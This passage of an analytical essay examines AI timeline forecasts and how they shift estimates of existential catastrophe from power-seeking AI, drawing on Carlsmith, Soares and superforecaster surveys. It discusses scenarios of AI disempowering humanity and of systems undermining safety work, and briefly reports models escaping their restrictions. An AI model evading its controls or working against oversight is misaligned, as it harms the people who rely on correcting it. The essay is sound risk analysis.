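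Newer forecasts of AI benchmarks have often been too low as well. Todd compared his own forecasts for FRI's expert panel, LEAP, and those of other participants with the results so far:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
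| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the older one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

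The largest error was in mathematics, where AI researchers had not expected AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. LEAP's experts expected faster progress, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

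When Todd wrote his assessment in late October 2026, nobody had formally validated OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and he thought validation could take several years. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, is now the safer example. It fits LEAP's wording well, but it fits the researchers' question less well because Alpöge supplied part of the approach. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an advance whose date is almost impossible to predict.

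Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for the math benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on the hacking benchmark Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

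AI researchers also did well in the first AI Impacts survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 forecasts of narrower milestones several years later and judged them "just right" overall. Researchers did worse in the next survey, in mid-2022. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do things that researchers had expected to take years, such as writing a history essay for school.

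Forecasts about the wider economy have mostly held up. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament similarly underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The feasibility premise falls somewhere between questions about benchmarks and questions about the economy. It concerns what AI can do rather than how many companies use it, but automating scientific research is much messier than passing a benchmark.

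### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare the actual pace of events with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%.

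The scenario was much too fast on SWE-bench Verified. It projected that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Its revenue projection for the end of 2025 was slightly too low, at $18 billion a year for the leading company, when OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. For September 2026 it projected $38 billion, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

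In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. They also list clear misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026, and AI companies were less secure than in the scenario.

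The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on which ones they include. It is still a good result for such an aggressive forecast. But the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario had one in 2027. A good grade for the scenario therefore supports the general direction of their thinking more than it supports their median dates.

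### What a miss over 18 months says about 2070

An error of a few years in either direction hardly affects a forecast for 2070. *AI 2027* placed full coding automation about two years after its publication. For it to arrive after 2070, progress would have to average about a twentieth of the scenario's pace. Even by the harshest assessment so far, actual progress has been more than ten times faster than that.

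Recent results matter more for choosing between methods. When each group's probabilities for what happened on the four AI questions in FRI's tournament are multiplied together, the specialists' total is about 65 times the superforecasters'. A reader who started out trusting the two groups equally might now favor the specialists at odds of 65 to 1.

That would be far too strong, because multiplying the numbers assumes the four results were independent surprises. All four depended on language models improving faster than expected between 2022 and 2025. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Todd's list has the same weakness, since one fast trend could explain most of it.

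Even the smaller ratio is about who understands AI in the short run. FRI found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Those estimates were of risk rather than feasibility, but the finding is a reason not to assume that people who were right about 2025 are also right about 2070.

### Averaging the methods

The simplest way to combine methods is to average their probabilities, giving each method the weight it deserves. Tetlock and colleagues found that simple averaging of people's answers did slightly better than a more elaborate statistical method for 25-year forecasts, but worse for 5- and 10-year forecasts.

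Before averaging, a forecaster should convert every method's answer into a probability of the same event. It makes no sense to average a survey's forecast for HLMI with a trend model's forecast for automated coding. Suppose someone has done this, and puts half the weight on trend models that give APS systems a 99% chance by 2070, 30% on surveys that imply 70%, and 20% on base rates that give 10%:

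0.50 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.725

The answer is about 73%. Changing the trend models' figure from 99% to 95% lowers it by only two percentage points, and doubling the base-rate figure to 20% raises it by two. Changing the weights does far more:

| Trend models | Surveys | Base rates | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 73% |
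| 30% | 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 37% |

Two people can therefore agree about every trend, survey and reference class and still be more than fifty percentage points apart. They would disagree mainly about how much weight to give methods that imply APS systems will arrive late or never. The table is the same whether the trend models put their arrival in 2029 or 2040.

Base rates may not deserve a weight of their own. Davidson meant his only as a starting point, which a forecaster would usually revise in light of the evidence. Someone who still gives base rates a 20% weight is acting as if there were a 20% chance that everything people have learned about AI since 1956 is worthless. A better reason for the 20% is that it stands in for the chance that the trends stop early, but then the forecaster should estimate that chance directly.

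Combining the odds instead of the probabilities, using a geometric mean with the same weights, gives 89%, because the trend models' odds of 99 to 1 pull the result up. This method makes sense if each forecasting method adds separate evidence. The ordinary average of the probabilities is correct if the forecaster thinks one of the methods is roughly right but doesn't know which.

A forecaster should also give some weight to the possibility that all the methods are wrong. If that weight is 10%, and the forecaster would put 50% on APS systems in that case, the example forecast falls from 73% to 70%. The effect is larger for someone who relies on trend models alone, whose forecast falls from 99% to 94%. The 50% is a guess, but assuming 0% would be a mistake, because APS systems could still arrive even if the methods are wrong about how AI will develop.

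The AI Futures Project makes adjustments of this kind. In August its model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly for "unknown unknowns". Lifland had moved an earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030 for a similar reason and was glad he had. Lifland's August forecast had a median of January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070 or never, even if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance to anything later than April 2030.

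### Why agreement between methods is weaker than it looks

In the same update, the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when an Automated Coder would arrive, based on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for extra confidence.

But the three estimates share a model of how effective compute grows, and the same few people guessed the inputs to all of them. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards inputs that confirmed what they already thought. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen results from a simplified version before he chose some of his.

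The wider literature has the same problem. Carlsmith supported his 65% with Cotra's model, which uses his own estimate of the brain's computing power. Davidson worked on both the base rates and Cotra's model, and Kokotajlo worked on both *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model. Superforecasters read the surveys of AI researchers, and forecasters generally read METR's graph.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

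n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent estimates. The 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between timeline methods, but a sixth forecast by someone who has read the other five would add very little.

### How the forecast should change each year

If a year passes without APS systems, the probability for 2070 should normally fall a little. Let P be the forecaster's probability of arrival by 2070, and let p be the part of it that they had placed on dates now past. The new probability is:

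(P − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose the forecaster at 73% had put 8% on arrival by the end of 2027. If nothing arrives by then, the new figure is 70%. The drop is larger over ten years, because the methods that expected an early arrival lose most of their weight. Here are some invented probabilities for 2036, with the same weights as before:

| Method | Weight now | Arrival by 2036 | Arrival by 2070 | Weight if nothing arrives by 2036 |
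|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend models | 50% | 90% | 99% | 11% |
| Surveys | 30% | 25% | 70% | 48% |
| Base rates | 20% | 3% | 10% | 41% |

The probability for 2070 would then be about 41%. The estimate from Davidson's rule alone would barely change over those ten years, because the rule assigns little probability to such AI becoming feasible in that period.

This calculation uses only the fact that APS systems haven't arrived, but each year also brings other evidence. In the Redwood Research post on software tasks that are easy to check, for example, the writer raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. No such system had appeared, but AI had become much better at large programming projects. A year of fast progress can raise the forecast for 2070 in the same way, and a year of stalled progress should lower it by more than this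 calculation does.

Once someone builds an APS system, the probability should go to 100%, though people may not agree on when that has happened.

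## How the timeline estimate changes the estimated risk

Someone who became certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but otherwise agreed with Carlsmith's 2021 report, would put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 8% instead of 5%. His credences in the other five premises multiply to:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

The total risk is this figure times the credence in feasibility:

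| Feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 65% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 95% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 7.9% |

By this arithmetic, lowering the probability of feasibility can change the risk estimate more than raising it can. Going from 65% to 10% cuts the estimate to less than a sixth, while going from 65% to 100% adds only about half. A forecaster who already puts the probability at 80% or 90% can't raise the risk estimate much further by reading more about timelines.

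### Carlsmith's later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total risk estimate to more than 10% without giving reasons. Greater confidence in feasibility can't explain this by itself. Even if he were certain that such AI would be feasible by 2070, his premises would give a total of 7.9%, and adding the one or two percentage points he allows for scenarios outside the premises would bring it to 9.9% at most. At least one of his other credences, or his allowance for other scenarios, must also have risen.

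One candidate is Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that AI systems go on to disempower humanity once their power-seeking has caused a trillion dollars of damage. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the reviewer who put 85% on feasibility, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising this credence to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes, but he gave no figure. Raising the 40% to 65%, with feasibility at 80%, would bring the total to 10.3%.

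Carlsmith gave another estimate in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying the entire future of the human species. This isn't directly comparable with his earlier figures, because it has no deadline, isn't limited to the six premises, and could mean anything from 10% to 99%.

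He explained that he had become more pessimistic after spending much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe. He thinks the plan depends on either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. With luck, people could control superintelligent agents without first making rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, weaker AI systems would have to make those advances quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure. People would struggle to check the work, and the systems might be trying to undermine it. These reasons concern how hard alignment is and how little time there may be for it, so they apply mainly to the later premises.

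### Risk by year of arrival

The calculation so far assumes that Carlsmith's other credences stay the same when the forecast for feasibility changes. This is unlikely, because a world where APS systems become feasible in 2030 differs in many ways from one where they become feasible in 2065. A better calculation gives each possible year of arrival its own risk:

risk by 2070 = sum over years t of P(first feasible in year t) × P(catastrophe by 2070, given that year)

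To keep the example short, suppose that APS systems can arrive only in 2030, 2050 or 2065, or after 2070. The table gives invented risks for each year, and four invented forecasters who accept those risks but disagree about timing:

| First feasible in | Catastrophe by 2070, given that year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 2050 | 8% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
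| 2065 | 2% | 25% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Feasible by 2070 | | 65% | 65% | 95% | 95% |
| Catastrophe by 2070 | | 5.1% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 12.2% |

A's total, for example, is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.051, the same as Carlsmith's. B is no more confident than A that such AI will be feasible by 2070, but expects it to arrive earlier, which alone raises the estimated risk by half. C is much more confident than B but has a lower total, because C puts most of the probability on a late arrival.

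D's total is more than twice A's, although they agree on how dangerous the arrival of APS systems would be in any given year. If D filled in Carlsmith's six premises, the probabilities for the last five would multiply to about 13% instead of 8%, because they are averages over the possible arrival years and D gives much more weight to 2030. Carlsmith's 2022 revision could therefore have come from shorter timelines after all. His credences in the later premises would still have had to rise, but expecting APS systems sooner could have been the reason.

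### Does an earlier arrival make catastrophe more likely?

The earlier APS systems become feasible, the more years there are before 2070 in which a catastrophe could happen. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.4% in every year after they become feasible, whenever that happens. The chance of catastrophe within n years is then 1 − 0.996^n. The chance by 2070 is 15% if APS systems become feasible in 2030, 8% if in 2050, and 2% if in 2065.

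The table lists the risks by 2070, so the whole pattern could be a result of that deadline. If so, a later arrival of advanced AI would move some of the danger past 2070 without reducing the chance that humanity ever loses control.

Treating the yearly risk as constant is a simplification. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a system that costs $100 billion to train in 2030 would cost about $400 million in 2050, even if algorithms don't improve. Many more organisations could then build one, and Carlsmith expects them to vary widely in how cautious they are. But the yearly risk could also fall if people learn to control APS systems in the first few years.

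Timing would also change the danger itself, most obviously because a later arrival gives researchers longer to work on alignment. Soares puts 85%, 95% and 95% on the three premises of Carlsmith's shortest version of the argument, which makes catastrophe 77% likely. Most of his hope comes from the possibility that "we have more time than I expect", and he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the time one group builds a sufficiently capable system and the time another group deploys one.

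Carlsmith is less pessimistic partly because he expects useful work to begin before that interval. He expects researchers to spend years studying systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide real data, with increasing help from AI tools. If he is right, the number of years before APS systems arrive matters less than the systems and tools researchers have during that time. Ten years studying systems that turn out to be nothing like APS systems might be less useful than two years studying systems that are nearly APS. An early arrival would have one advantage, because APS systems built in 2030 would probably resemble the models researchers can study now.

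Accidents with weaker systems could also prompt governments and companies to act. Carlsmith expects a good number of these "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar failure, and cites nuclear power, which some countries cut back after high-profile accidents. Soares answers that Covid-19 was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet the world didn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and people had to turn off the internet to stop it, the backlash could include research bans and threats to bomb other countries' computing clusters. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough, but doubts it will happen, because a system would have to be powerful enough to kill millions but too weak to kill everyone.

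Events in 2026 fit either view. OpenAI paused training after its models escaped their restrictions, which is the kind of response Carlsmith expects. But the pauses were short, and a company is more likely to accept a short pause after a small incident than a long one after a failure that its competitors are ready to exploit.

Warning shots help only if people have time to respond, so the speed of progress matters as well. According to Carlsmith, rapid progress leaves people with less experience of failures and less time to correct them, and it turns a lead of a few months into a bigger advantage in capability. If APS systems come in the next few years, it will probably be because AI has started to automate AI research, and progress is then likely to stay fast for a while. But progress could also be slow until 2055 and then become very fast, which might leave less time to react than if APS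 systems arrived in 2032 through steady scaling.

Soares thinks that by the time AI contributes much to its own development, the outcome depends mostly on how well people have prepared, and much less on whether the last stage takes three months or three years.

Competition makes safety harder, because a careful company falls behind a careless one if its safer system costs more or does less (a disadvantage researchers call an "alignment tax"), unless the two coordinate. If advanced AI arrives early, companies or countries have less time to negotiate an agreement. If it arrives late, more competitors might be involved, because computation would be cheaper. It's therefore unclear whether competition makes an early or a late arrival more dangerous, but more time for research and slower progress both make a late arrival safer. On balance, an earlier arrival is probably more dangerous, but the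 evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Where the superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment's superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, yet they put the risk of catastrophe at only 1%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their May 2023 median for each premise. The six medians multiply to about 0.21%. The last column shows what this product would be if Carlsmith's credence replaced the superforecasters' median for that premise alone.

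| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Their product with Carlsmith's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.17% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.14% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 0.54% |
| Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.50% |

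The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for feasibility, incentives and the difficulty of alignment. Their medians for these three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the remaining three, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower overall risk estimate therefore comes entirely from what they expect to happen once people can build APS systems that are hard to align. The largest difference is over whether humans would regain control after a very costly failure.

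Carlsmith isn't inclined to defer to the superforecasters on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, since this is largely a question of ethics. That is reasonable, but their disagreement on this premise explains little of the gap between their risk estimates. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.5% chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, and his probabilities imply 5.4%.

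The superforecasters' 1% estimate for catastrophe is about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. These figures needn't match, because the median for each premise can come from a different person. Some superforecasters also gave overall probabilities far above what their own answers implied. In the first round, one of the AI experts gave six answers that multiply to 0.4%, but then put the overall probability at 15%.

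The superforecasters gave a still higher figure on a separate question. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they put 6% on humanity going extinct, or having its potential drastically curtailed, by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. This assumption removes the chance that the technology never arrives, and AGI is a harder milestone than APS systems. The question also describes the catastrophe directly, so the forecasters didn't have to judge whether disempowerment counts as one.

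The later deadline, 2200 rather than 2070, may matter most. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the yearly risk were constant after that, a 6% risk by 2200 would mean only about 0.8% by 2070. For comparison, the superforecasters' 1% for catastrophe by 2070 comes to 1.25% if APS systems are feasible (0.01/0.80). They may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are less inconsistent than they look.

How much a timeline forecast changes the estimated risk depends on these conditional risks. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of feasibility raises Carlsmith's original estimate of catastrophe by about 0.8 points, the superforecasters' by about 0.1, and Soares' by about nine. New evidence that APS systems are close should therefore raise Soares' estimate substantially but hardly change a typical superforecaster's, unless it also changes the superforecaster's mind about whether people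 could regain control.

### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from how he divided up the argument. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. With n steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination.

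Multiplying is correct if each probability really is conditional on the earlier steps. The difficulty is in imagining a world where those steps have come true, and in recognising how much that would teach us. For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and a disaster takes three failures. An incompetent world makes each failure with a probability of 90%, and a competent one with a probability of 10%. Before we know which world we are in, each failure has a probability of 50%, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But the true probability of all three is:

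0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

Someone who conditioned properly would still give the first failure a 50% probability. After that failure, they would strongly suspect that the world was incompetent, so they would give the second failure 82% and the third 89%. The three probabilities also multiply to 36.5%.

Soares also argues that there may be several routes to catastrophe, so if one of Carlsmith's premises is false, something else could still go wrong. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his figure a lower bound, but he thinks nearly every such scenario involves APS systems, enormous damage and disempowerment. The main exceptions he can think of are systems that people build without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, and systems that people deploy by accident. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that such exceptions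 make up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be 10%, well above the 6% or 7% implied by his allowance of a point or two.

Carlsmith's main reply is that some outcomes do require many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Treating that as a single claim would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks an argument should have one step for each separate uncertainty, and that any common cause linking several steps should be a premise itself. In the invented example above, that premise would be the world's incompetence.

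His three-premise version, which he wrote partly to check whether the number of steps mattered, gives:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046

This is close to Carlsmith's original answer, but it is a weak check, because he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions. The version that asks whether things go well gives about a 95% chance of a good outcome. Soares objects that this version favours survival, just as the original did, because any one lucky break is enough. He offers a version in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Giving these 50%, 75% and 60% leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that humanity surely has some chance even if one of the three is missing, so the result depends mostly on whether all of them are necessary.

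Other people's answers don't settle whether the six-premise format lowers estimates. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports working through the premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. His answer could be close to Carlsmith's because the format pushes people towards low numbers, or because two informed people simply agree. Soares got 69% with the six-premise version and 77% with the three-premise one. The format seems to have lowered his answer, but by much less than the gap between his answer and Carlsmith's.

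### The opposite worry

A detailed story can also make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith says his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He tried to allow for this in his credences but doesn't say by how much.

One commenter on the draft report defended breaking the argument into steps because forecasters in geopolitics tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The commenter thinks asking what else would have to be true usually lowers their estimates. Listing separate routes to disaster, by contrast, can push estimates too high, because several stories that each sound possible may together make disaster seem almost certain. Another commenter found Carlsmith's 5% estimate for catastrophe far too low, since it means being 95% confident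 that there won't be one. But high confidence that a particular event won't happen within fifty years isn't unusual, and whether it is justified here depends on the premises.

Neither worry justifies adjusting the estimate by any particular amount. Yudkowsky and Soares identify a real mistake, but it is easy to overcorrect for it without knowing how closely the premises are linked. It is more useful to ask what would make several premises true together. A very early arrival is a good candidate, because it could leave less time for alignment research and for recovering from failures.

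Carlsmith's uncertainty about the total risk is much larger than the feasibility premise alone could produce. In the comments under the draft report, he said that the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for all the premises. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. To reach 40%, someone certain of feasibility would need credences averaging about 83% in the other five premises. The evidence for those premises is thin. In a 2023 review, Hadshar called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive" and concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that the existential risk is large or that there is none.
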